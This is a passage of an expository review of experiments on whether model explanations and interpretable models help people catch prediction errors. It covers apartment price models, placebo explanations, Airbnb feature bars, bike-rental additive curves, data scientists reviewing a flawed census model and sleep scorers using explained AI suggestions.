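A detector will also miss errors in cases that look normal. The ordinary apartment between the two unusual ones had one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet. The model priced it at $900,000, but it had sold for $1.17 million. Nothing about its layout would trigger a warning, and a user who relies on warnings might examine such an apartment less carefully.

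Hiding the formula by default would give most people the black-box screen, which helped people correct the predictions for both unusual apartments when there was no message. The risk is that people will open the formula when a price surprises them. Someone puzzled by $1.1 million for 350 square feet could look up the coefficients, find that the sum is correct, and accept the price. To test this, researchers would have to compare everyone who has the option, whether or not they open the formula, with everyone who doesn't, because people who choose to open it may be more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

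## When the added detail says nothing useful

People who saw the model's coefficients corrected its worst price predictions less, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed to information overload. Another possibility is that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with any explanation, regardless of content. Researchers can test this with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about how the model works. If people accept predictions as readily with a placebo as with a real explanation, the content can't be what convinced them.

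If any added detail persuades people, they only have to see that it is there. This differs from the idea that the formula makes an absurd price seem justified, which requires people to read the formula and believe it.

### Trust junk

Wall, Matzen and colleagues use the term "trust junk" in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* for information that raises people's trust in a model without any meaningful connection to it. They drew on 65 papers about design and trust. In one of their examples, a designer lists papers about deep learning techniques similar to the one she used. Most users can't judge her model from such a list, but seeing it may make them trust the model more.

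They also say that when a screen holds too much, users ignore most of it and rely on whatever seems simplest, such as a star rating or the system's stated confidence. On the apartment screen, that is the model's price estimate. Overload could therefore lead people to accept a bad estimate even if the formula hasn't convinced them.

Wall and colleagues suggest that a misleading explanation works best at a middle level of detail, enough to convince people but not to overwhelm them or make them question the output. Two coefficients might be near that level and eight beyond it, which would fit the finding that the CLEAR-8 group's predictions tended to differ most from the model's on ordinary apartments. But this is weak evidence, because anyone can decide which level counts as the middle after seeing the results.

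More detail does not persuade everyone. Wall and colleagues discuss an experiment with charts of COVID-19 forecasts, in which trust rose as the charts showed more forecasts, leveling off at six to nine. One participant distrusted charts with few lines because the forecasters might not have investigated enough. Another found charts with many lines too busy. Yet the most trusted charts showed a single forecast or a shaded range, and people who used them predicted the trend poorly.

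### Reasons without content

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues ran at a library copy machine. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment. A researcher asked people who were about to use the machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 percent if she said she was in a rush. If she said "because I have to make copies," which explains nothing, 93 percent agreed.

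Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, ten in each of three groups, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations, such as a message that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The third read how the app used those details to calculate calories and nutrients, and saw the certainty of each recommendation.

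| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Eight people in the placebo group felt that they understood the algorithm, although the app had told them nothing about it. The four in that group who chose the salad said they had put the algorithm's recommendation above the mother's tastes, so they had noticed the conflict. Overload cannot explain their choice, because it works by keeping people from noticing such conflicts.

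The groups were tiny, and Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing them statistically. An exact test of 0 out of 10 against 4 out of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.09. Combining the two groups that saw explanations lowers it to about 0.03, but one would choose that comparison after seeing the numbers. Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it meant losing much progress.

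The placebo also contained a little information. In one message, the researchers told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is worthless, but the group without explanations was not told that the meal would give the best result. Some people may have chosen the salad simply because they believed that claim.

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, tested a placebo explanation on a website that recommends math exercises. The site told one group of teenagers only that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. This group did not differ significantly on any measure of trust from teenagers who got no explanation, and its median ratings of the site's competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups. A real explanation, which included how many attempts other students had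 needed, raised a combined trust score above that of both other groups. With 37 participants, the experiment would probably have missed any effect of the placebo smaller than about one standard deviation. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any explanation increases trust.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several. In one, by Pias and colleagues, placebos strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. In another, by Bingjie Liu, they increased trust only when people thought a human had given the explanation. Ooge and colleagues mention a third, by Nourani and colleagues, in which placebos made people think an image-recognition system was less accurate. Perhaps people recognize a placebo more easily when they can check it. A person can tell that a highlighted patch of an image is irrelevant,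 but she can't check whether an algorithm needs her mother's height.

### Random bars for Airbnb prices

A much larger experiment used a placebo that was hard to recognize as one. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each ten pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, people saw both models' predictions for one listing, how far off each prediction was, and a bar chart of feature importance for each model. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

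The researchers had trained one model in each pair on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. They tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse, and counted an answer as correct if the person chose the New York model. Someone guessing would be correct about 50 percent of the time.

The charts all had the same style, but the meaning of the bars depended on the group. For two groups, the bars showed the weights of linear models fitted with either ridge or lasso. Both methods keep the weights small, and lasso also sets some of them to zero. A third group saw bars from SHAP, which divides any model's prediction among the model's inputs. For the placebo group, the researchers drew the weights at random.

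The ridge and lasso bars showed the models' own weights, so those two groups saw transparent models, much like the CLEAR groups in the apartment experiments. Only the SHAP bars were an explanation added to a black box, although Dinu and colleagues call all of their models black boxes.

The researchers also used two versions of the data, one with 19 numerical features and one with eight more, most of them categories such as room type. The table shows how often people chose correctly and how much more accurate the New York model was. The accuracy difference is calculated from the published scores, which were between 0.4 and 0.65 for most models.

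| Bars | Correct, 19 features | Accuracy gap | Correct, 27 features | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 0.01 | 46.7% | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 0.01 | 54.3% | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 0.20 | 69.5% | 0.36 |

Over both versions, only people with SHAP bars were right more often than those with random bars, which served as the placebo. People with SHAP bars were right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for random bars, 54.2 percent for lasso bars, and 50.9 percent for ridge bars.

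The placebo group's 60.2 percent looks odd, because random bars contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people ignored the bars and picked the model with the smaller error on the current listing, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy gives the correct answer for five of the ten listings in the 19-feature version and six of the ten in the other, which nearly matches the group's 49.5 and 60.2 percent. They present this explanation as speculation to test. If it is right, people may have ignored the bars because they were overloaded, as Wall and colleagues would expect, but they may just as well have seen that the bars made no sense.

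SHAP's advantage may come from the models as much as from the bars. In the 27-feature version, the SHAP group compared models that differed by 0.36, by far the largest gap, so the better one may have been easier to spot. The errors this group saw may also have pointed to the better model more often. In the 19-feature version, the SHAP group's models differed by 0.20, but people were right only 3 points more often than with random bars.

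The ridge and lasso results for 19 features are even less informative. The New York and Los Angeles models were almost equally accurate, so choosing the "wrong" one was hardly a mistake. Dinu and colleagues still treat the ridge group's relative success there as support for the view that simpler models are easier to interpret.

With 27 features, ridge users did 13.5 points worse than the placebo group, although their two models differed clearly in accuracy. With about 1,000 answers in each group, this gap would be about six standard errors if the answers were independent. They are not quite independent, because everyone judged the same ten listings, and the listing affected people's success more than almost anything else. The real weights may have misled people who followed the instruction to judge by intuition, since a bad model can have sensible-looking weights.

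The experiment offers one test of whether too much detail makes people worse at judging models, because its charts showed between 1 and 19 bars. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of bars affected accuracy. Their estimate was 0.02 (95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.06) in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If this is the change for each extra bar, the interval doesn't rule out a large effect. At its lower end, someone who is right 55 percent of the time with one bar would be right about 42 percent of the time with 19. The benefit of extra information could also have offset the harm of extra clutter.

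This experiment is less useful for learning about persuasion. Both models in a pair came with a chart, so if charts make people trust a model more, they would raise trust in both and leave the choice unchanged. Detecting persuasion would have required a group without charts, or a pair in which only one model had one. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept a particular price. The placebo shows how little the real bars helped people compare models, but not whether seeing bars beside a bad price would make people more likely to accept it.

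### Satisfied users who learned nothing

People's ratings are a poor way to tell useful explanations from empty ones. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the age at which each of several fictional Americans should file for Social Security, the public pension, to get the largest total payout. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group of 63 saw only the answer, a second also read a placebo that added no new information, and a third also read an explanation of how the best age depends on the facts of the case. All three groups then solved ten more cases without help, for bonuses that shrank with each year their answer was off.

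People rated the useful explanations and the placebos as equally satisfying, but those who read the useful ones made smaller errors on the test (p = 0.0025). The placebo group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in errors (p = 0.47) or bonuses (p = 0.85). If extra text alone had overloaded people, the placebo group should have learned less than the group without explanations. No such loss appeared, but the messages were short and the test could have missed a small loss.

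The useful explanations reduced errors significantly compared with placebos but not compared with no explanation (p = 0.07), although they raised bonuses compared with both. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers add a placebo group so that they don't credit an explanation's content with the effect of merely having one. The Social Security results suggest also keeping a group without explanations, because an explanation that works better than a placebo may not work better than no explanation.

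In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an experiment with chess puzzles, people again found placebo explanations about as satisfying as useful ones and scored higher with the useful ones. But they did not find placebos significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so an empty explanation does not reliably please people.

Both experiments tested learning. The explanations described correct answers, so participants had no wrong advice to catch.

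### Arguments for and against an answer

The clearest evidence that explanations persuade people comes from explanations that do have content. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026) tested how people judged answers from language models. Some people also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it produced while working toward the answer) or an explanation it produced afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones gave arguments both for and against the answer.

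Overload doesn't easily explain this result. People who read arguments on both sides probably had more to take in than people who read one side, so if overload were the cause, they should have judged worse. They judged better, presumably because reading both sides gave them a reason to doubt. The red message in the fourth apartment experiment may have worked the same way.

The comparison has limits because a language model produces an argument for the particular answer it has given, and a fluent argument can make a wrong answer sound right. The coefficients in the apartment experiments were the same for every apartment and were not written to justify a particular price, such as $1.5 million.

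### A placebo for the apartment experiment

For ordinary apartments, people who saw coefficients followed the model more closely only in the third experiment, which is evidence against a general effect of detail. The results may still be consistent with a narrower effect, in which people look for reassurance only when a price surprises them.

None of the placebo experiments tested whether visible coefficients make people accept a wrong price, so they can't show why the harm occurred. Researchers could find out by adding different things to the black-box screen for apartment 12, since the results would differ depending on which of the three explanations is right. One group would see the real coefficients. A second would see the same number of useless figures about the model, such as its version number and last update date. A third would see the same number of figures unrelated to the model,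 such as the listing's reference code.

| Added to the screen | If overload is the cause | If any detail about the model persuades | If the formula seems to justify the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real coefficients | Less correction | Less correction | Less correction |
| Useless numbers about the model | Less correction | Less correction | No change |
| Numbers about something else | Less correction | No change | No change |

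The arrows and "model" box on the black-box screen may already have worked as a mild placebo. A fair test would include a group that sees the apartment's features and the predicted price without the arrows or the box.

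## Bike-rental experiments with curves instead of coefficients

In the apartment experiments, people saw a model's fixed coefficients. Many readable models use curves instead, like the additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients. Curves might help people more, because an odd bump shows where in an input's range the model is likely to be wrong. Two experiments showed people curves from models of hourly bike rentals. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, compared people who saw a model's curves with people who did not. An overlapping team, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, showed all participants the curves of a model that the researchers had deliberately made worse.

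### A prediction as a sum of curves

An additive model starts from a constant and adds one amount for each input:

prediction = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a curve, and its height at the input's current value is the amount to add. The constant is usually the average of what the model predicts, which for the bike data is about 190 rentals an hour. Suppose that at 8 am on a cold, breezy Tuesday the curves have these made-up heights: +140 for the hour, +20 for a working day, −70 for the temperature and −10 for the wind. The prediction is

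190 + 140 + 20 − 70 − 10 = 270 bikes.

A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. With a coefficient for the hour, the model would have to raise or lower its prediction by the same amount every hour from midnight to 11 pm. A curve can rise for the morning commute, fall, and rise again in the evening.

People multiply a coefficient by the input's value, whereas with a curve they find the value on the horizontal axis and read off the height. To see what a change would do, they subtract one height from another. This is less exact than multiplying, but it lets people see the input's whole range at once. If a curve rises at high wind speeds, anyone who has cycled in strong wind can see that something is wrong, even before looking at an individual prediction. The $350,000 per bathroom in the apartment formula had no such visible sign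 of error, because it was one number for every apartment.

However, a curve for one input can't show an error that comes from a combination of inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of the same bike data in which 8 am adds 246 bikes on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An ordinary additive model has only one curve for the hour, so its value for 8 am falls in between. Averaging over a week with five working days gives about +141, which is 105 too low for a Tuesday and 263 too high for a Sunday. The separate amount for the type of day can't fix this, because it shifts every hour by the same amount.

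The apartment formula had the same kind of flaw because it gave a bathroom the same value whatever the size of the home. In the bike model, the curve for the hour has a sensible morning peak and the amount for the type of day also looks reasonable, so someone checking them separately would probably approve both.

### What people get from reading curves

A locally additive model handles this problem by keeping several curves for an input and choosing among them by a simple condition, such as whether it is a working day. On the bike data, these conditions cut the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, from about 100 bikes to 62. But the plots are harder to read. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 bikes on a working day but raises it by 134 on a day off, so a reader who picks the wrong curve gets the direction of the change wrong as well as its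 size.

The researchers who proposed these models tested how well 25 people could read them. About half rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. The participants answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour, first using the curves and then using a rival model's heatmaps, which use color to show the joint effect of two inputs. They got 54 percent of the answers right with the curves and 34 percent with the heatmaps. On the question of how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, the figures were 40 and 12 percent.

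This is evidence only about simulation, since nobody had to judge whether a prediction was wrong. The comparison also favored the curves, because everyone used them first and had practiced with them on a simpler example, while the heatmaps appeared only with the bike data. Even with the better display, people got almost half of the answers wrong, which is perhaps the more useful result.

People can also read a curve correctly without questioning it. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) asked 108 people with management experience to study an additive model of bike rentals and write down five insights that a manager could use. They offered a bonus for good insights and scored each one from 0 to 6 for how specific it was, how well it used the context and how many variables it connected. The average score was below 2. Most insights only described the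 plots, for instance that rentals increase toward the evening, although participants rated the models as very useful.

Rosenberger and colleagues did not ask participants to look for errors, and they might have found some if they had tried. But a person who only describes a curve treats its shape as a fact about bike rentals, and would probably also treat a false bump in the curve as a fact.

### Choosing a model with or without its curves

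Bohlen and colleagues asked whether seeing a model's curves makes people more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had shown in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its predictions, even slightly, but had told participants nothing about how the model worked. Bohlen and colleagues repeated the experiment with bike rentals and showed about half of the participants the model's curves.

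They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 20 who failed attention checks. The remaining 280 learned that demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes an hour, that it averaged 190, and that the model was off by 80 on average. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three rules:

- use the model's predictions unchanged or do without them,
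- use them with changes of up to 50 bikes or do without them, or
- see all the predictions and change them freely.

Under each rule, some people saw curves for all six inputs and the others did not, giving a 3 × 2 design with six groups. People under the first two rules decided once, just before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model. Those who declined made all 20 without seeing its predictions.

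| Group | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 47 of 92 (51.1%) |
| Changes of up to 50 bikes allowed | 65 of 88 (73.9%) |
| Saw the curves | 62 of 97 (63.9%) |
| Did not see the curves | 50 of 83 (60.2%) |

The right to adjust made a clear difference to whether people chose the model (p = 0.003), as in the earlier experiment. The curves made no significant difference (p = 0.724), much as visible coefficients did not reliably make people follow the apartment model more closely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the curves' effect, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 11 percentage points fewer people choosing the model to about 18 points more. So the curves may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

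The average errors, in bikes per prediction, also left the question open.

| Rule | With curves | Without curves |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Changes of up to 50 bikes allowed | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Free changes | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| All participants | 108.75 | 115.90 |

People who saw the curves had smaller errors under every rule, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.09 in the analysis of variance). The bottom row slightly understates the difference because more of the people with curves worked under the rule that produced the largest errors. Weighting the three rules equally gives a difference of 9.7 bikes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 bikes worse with the curves to 21 bikes better. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

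The largest gap, about 15 bikes, occurred in the condition where nobody could change the model's predictions. Everyone in that condition who accepted the model had exactly the model's error, with or without curves. So if the gap is real, either more people accepted the model after seeing its curves, or those who declined it made better guesses of their own. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from the curves how demand depends on the weather and the time of day. That would be a benefit, like the rule of thumb people seem to have picked up in the pilot for the third apartment experiment, but it is unrelated to catching the model's mistakes.

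The group that could change predictions freely is the closest match to the apartment experiments. In that group, people with curves were off by 6 fewer bikes than people without them, with a confidence interval from about 4 bikes worse to 16 better. These are averages over 20 ordinary predictions. The researchers did not include predictions they knew were badly wrong, so the average could hide a benefit for ordinary cases and a harm for unusual ones, or the reverse.

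Bohlen and colleagues offer several reasons why the curves had so little effect. People saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model. The curves also describe the model in general, so a person predicting rentals for one rainy evening must work out what they imply for that evening. The researchers did not measure whether anyone studied the curves.

### How 68 people beat the model

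Of the 280 participants, 68 made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of these had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the predictions helped people find and correct the model's shortcomings.

In the published counts, 68 people declined the model and predicted alone, and only one of them did better than the model. Another 47 had to submit its predictions unchanged, so they could only tie with it. The remaining 165 saw the predictions and could alter them, and 67 of them, or 41 percent, did better than the model. The total who beat the model is therefore also 68, which is a coincidence.

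This model is very hard to beat without its help, but 41 percent is weak evidence that people could tell where it was wrong. Someone who copies all 20 predictions and then changes one at random by a few bikes will beat the model about half the time. The averages don't suggest much skill either. People who could change the predictions freely were off by about 100 bikes, compared with 80 for the model in general, and Bohlen and colleagues say that most departures from the model made the predictions worse.

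Having access to the predictions is also different from seeing the curves. Bohlen and colleagues do not say how many of the 67 had seen the curves, so we can't attribute this result to transparency.

### A model with weak regions

Kruschel and colleagues again used bike rentals and an additive model, but they trained it on a random fraction of the data to make it worse, so that users would have something to correct. This raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130 and gave its curves implausible features, such as higher demand at high wind speeds.

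Very windy hours are rare. If only a few remain in the training data, and most happen to fall on warm afternoons after work, the model may attribute to the wind rentals that are due to the time and temperature. It will then predict too many rentals in almost any strong wind.

A systematic weak region is a range of inputs where a model is repeatedly wrong. Someone who keeps using the model can discover such a region from experience. If the model's predictions have been far too high on three windy mornings, she can lower its prediction on the fourth without knowing how it works. Apartment 12, the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, posed a different problem because people saw such an apartment only once, at the end, without learning a selling price.

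The 42 participants, also recruited from Prolific, had jobs that involve making decisions. They spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. They first practiced reading curves. The researchers then told them the model's average error and that the bike company had had trouble with inaccurate predictions.

People then worked through 16 practice cases. For each one, they saw the model's prediction and its curves, gave their own prediction, and then learned how accurate they and the model had been and what bonus they would have earned. The model was accurate on eight of these cases and poor on the other eight, which the researchers had picked from regions where the weakened model differed most from one trained on all the data. In the final phase, people predicted a new, comparable set of cases without feedback and could earn a real bonus of up to £8.

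People beat the model clearly. Their average error was 99.31 bikes and the model's was 120.56 (t(41) = −6.96, p < 0.001).

The researchers then tested whether people knew where the model was weak. In each of eight questions, people had to pick from six options the range of values in which the model was substantially wrong. They chose correctly about 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. That is the score they would get if they knew about one in five answers and guessed the rest at random. They also answered eight questions about what the curves showed and got about 48 percent right, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

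Some of the correct answers may have come from common sense. A person who has forgotten the wind curve might still guess that a bad model predicts poorly in strong winds. Kruschel and colleagues tried to prevent this by defining the weak regions from the model's actual behavior, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate knowledge of the model from intuition about bike rentals.

### A chat assistant and a page of fixed answers

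The experiment mainly compared two kinds of help with reading the curves during practice. One group could use a chat assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, that had access to the prediction model and could answer questions about a particular case. The other group had a fixed list of questions and answers on the same topics. Kruschel and colleagues expected the assistant to work better because it could adapt to what each person wanted to know.

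| | Chat assistant | Fixed answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 0.64 |
| Correct answers about the curves | 50% | 47% | 0.63 |
| Weak regions identified | 34% | 31% | 0.55 |

The assistant did no better than the fixed answers on any of these measures. With 42 people in the study, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in error runs from about 10 bikes in the assistant's favor to about 15 against it, and 10 bikes is almost half of the amount by which people beat the model. Kruschel and colleagues write that the differences were so small that they would not expect a larger sample to change the result much, which is too confident given this interval.

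People also used the help only modestly, so the experiment is better evidence about offering an assistant than about conversing with one. Everyone had help available, so the results can't show whether both kinds were useful or neither was.

### Why the curves may not deserve the credit

Kruschel and colleagues had no black-box group, so we can't conclude that a readable model helped people correct its errors. Everyone saw the curves, and we don't know how well people would have done without them. People can also improve on a bad prediction without a transparent model. In the apartment experiments, the model's price for apartment 11 was far too high, and people with a model improved on it on average, although half of them could not see the coefficients.

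People in the later experiment may have beaten the model mainly because it was weak. They ended up about 99 bikes off, while the model's average error was about 121. People in the free-change group of Bohlen and colleagues ended up about 100 bikes off, nearly the same error, but did worse than their model, whose average error was about 80. The cases and the training differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

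People can also improve on a poor model without noticing where it fails. They only need to mix its predictions with guesses of their own, as long as the two tend to err in different cases. Bohlen and colleagues' results suggest how good such guesses might be. If the model was off by 80 bikes on their 20 cases as well, people who declined it under the first rule must have been off by about 179. Suppose such a person's errors are unrelated to those of the weakened model, and she gives its prediction a weight of 69 percent every time. Then her average error is

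(179 × 120.56) / √(179² + 120.56²) ≈ 100 bikes,

which is almost exactly what people achieved.

The close match is partly luck, since the 179 comes from different people and cases, and people rarely combine estimates so well. The same method predicts an error of about 73 bikes for users of the better model, but their actual error was much higher. The calculation shows only that a lower error doesn't prove that people recognized the weak regions. Their answers to the eight questions are better evidence that they recognized some of those regions, but not that the curves were the reason.

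The conditions were also much more favorable than in the apartment experiments.

| | First apartment experiment | Kruschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the model's workings | Half of the people with a model | Everyone |
| Warning that predictions had been inaccurate | None reported | Before practice |
| Practice with feedback | 10 apartments | 16 cases |
| Practice on the kind of error tested later | No | Yes, in 8 cases |
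| Pay | Flat $2.50 | £7.46 plus up to £8 for accuracy |

People in both experiments got feedback during practice. But no practice apartment had three bathrooms, so the apartment participants couldn't learn from practice to distrust the model's price for a three-bathroom apartment. The bike participants, by contrast, practiced on the same regions where the model would fail again.

The warning was less specific than the red message in the fourth apartment experiment, but people learned from it before they began that disagreeing with the model was reasonable, and half of the practice cases confirmed this. Kruschel and colleagues recognize that so many errors may have changed how much people relied on the model. Users who expect half the predictions to be poor will examine each one more closely than users whose model is usually right.

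Paying people for accuracy and telling them the model's average error probably isn't enough on its own. Bohlen and colleagues also did both, yet most of their participants' changes made good predictions worse. They gave people no comparable training on where the model predicts poorly. The training may have mattered most, but we can't be sure, because the two models also differed in quality.

The curves could still have helped. Someone who sees the wind curve climb can understand why the model's predictions were too high on two windy mornings, and can expect the same error at other windy hours she hasn't practiced on. Someone using a black-box model would have to compare the cases to find the common factor. Transparency had a better chance to help here than with apartment 12, because here the error is visible in the model's workings. To test whether the curves helped, researchers would have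 to give a second group the same warning, practice and bonus but hide the curves.

For their full study, Kruschel and colleagues plan to vary the curves, the feedback and the kind of help separately, and to include a black-box group and a group that gets no help. They also want a more realistic share of errors and questions that better distinguish knowledge of the model from intuition. In the proceedings of the 2026 European Conference on Information Systems, they still describe their results as preliminary and the full study as planned. The full study does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

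If the black-box group does as well as the others, practice with feedback would be enough to explain why people beat the model. If it does worse, that would be good evidence that curves help people correct recurring errors. The result might not apply to a case like apartment 12, where the user has no earlier errors to learn from and the error comes from a combination of features that no single curve can show.

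## Trained users in data science, sleep medicine and child welfare

The participants in the apartment experiment were laypeople. A broker might have rejected the predicted price of apartment 12 with or without seeing the formula, and a professional model builder might have spotted the formula's weakness. Studies of data scientists, sleep specialists and child-welfare workers bear on these possibilities, but none repeats the apartment experiment with experts.

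### Data scientists and a faulty dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use readable displays to find problems in a model and its data. The team included Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, who also worked on the apartment experiments, and Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia model.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they run into at work. They then built those problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census, trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched eleven data scientists explore the results. Six saw the curves of an additive model, and five saw SHAP charts of a more complicated one. Both models were right about 90 percent of the time.

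| Problem | What the researchers did | Who recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10 percent of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Repeated input | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary grouping | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
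| Outdated data | Asked whether a model from 1994 would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Of the six problems, most people recognized only the two that were not faults in the data. The question about 1994 nearly revealed the answer, and people could discover by trying that they learned little from 20 errors. Eleven people had 44 chances to find one of the four faults in the data and did so 11 times, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

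The false ages should have been easy to see on a curve. Suppose the data included 100 people aged 38, and 30 of them earned more than $50,000. If someone relabels another 100 high earners as 38, the share becomes 130 out of 200, or 65 percent, while the shares at 37 and 39 barely change. The curve then spikes at 38 alone, which makes no sense as a pattern in real careers. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

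Another participant compared averages in the data, found the same pattern as in the SHAP chart, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. This check could not have exposed the false ages, because any analysis of the same data would reproduce them. It is similar to adding up the apartment formula, getting $1.5 million and concluding that the price is right.

### Misread charts and a willingness to use the model

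Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. The survey used the same data, models and displays, but respondents could not explore the data themselves.

Most participants misread the charts. One axis of each chart showed a score, which is roughly how much an input contributes to the prediction. Only 5.6 percent could accurately explain the score in a chart of one person's prediction, and 1.9 percent could do so for charts of a single input. About half did not understand the score at all, and many of them mistook it for the prediction itself or the person's actual income group. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP.

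The researchers showed 97 of the 197 respondents some charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, these respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable (p < 0.001), but they did not mention suspicions significantly more often and rated the model about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents gave it a favorable rating, even though everyone's model had learned from faulty data. Some people apparently had doubts but did not act on them.

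People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience correlated only weakly with lower confidence, although Kaur and colleagues call the relationship strong. The correlations were −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model, so experience accounts for about 3 and 7 percent of the variation. The researchers had not preregistered these analyses. One respondent with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts, while another with two months worried about the spike in the late thirties.

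Everyone in both parts of the study had a display, so we can't tell whether the displays helped people find faults or discouraged them from looking further. The task was also closer to the pneumonia project than to the apartment experiments, because people were mostly reviewing a whole model before anyone used it. These results suggest that this kind of review, which is supposed to be the main strength of readable models, depends heavily on the reviewer. Caruana and colleagues knew that asthma is dangerous, so they noticed a curve showing the opposite. Most of the data scientists did not know the census data, and they had no special knowledge of incomes to check the curves against.

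This is early evidence, and both the tools and people's familiarity with them may have changed since 2020. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten machine-learning practitioners could answer questions with a different explanation tool, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. The study stresses that even experienced users need good tutorials. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) reports that practitioners most wanted tools that explain a model after training but seldom used them. Neither finding shows whether people catch errors with these tools. *Model Science* (2025) still cites Kaur and her colleagues as evidence that data scientists misinterpret explanation tools and become overconfident.

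### Sleep scorers with an explained black box

Sleep specialists diagnose disorders such as apnea partly by counting arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, gave eight professional scorers an AI that suggests where arousals begin. All eight had worked in sleep diagnostics for at least four years, and more than half for over ten.

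Each scorer worked under four conditions, with about three hours of a different patient's overnight recording in each. In two conditions, the AI's suggestions were on the screen from the start. In the other two, scorers first marked the arousals by themselves and then reviewed the recording with the suggestions as a quality check. One condition in each pair included explanations with the suggestions.

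Kraft and colleagues call the explained version "white-box," but the AI is a deep neural network whose calculations nobody can follow. A separate method called DeepLIFT estimated afterwards which parts of which signals contributed most to a suggestion. In the terms used for the apartment models, this is a black box with an explanation added, so Rudin's objection that such explanations can be unfaithful applies. The researchers knew that the explanations for some signals might contain artifacts, and they saw this as a chance to see whether scorers noticed.

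The explained version also showed the network's confidence at every moment and the threshold above which it suggests an arousal. These are the network's actual output and the rule for using it, not estimates of what it did. They could help a scorer decide which suggestions to doubt even if the DeepLIFT charts were useless. Scorers rated the confidence trace and the charts for individual suggestions about equally helpful, but the two always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

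### Where the gains of 18 and 30 percent come from

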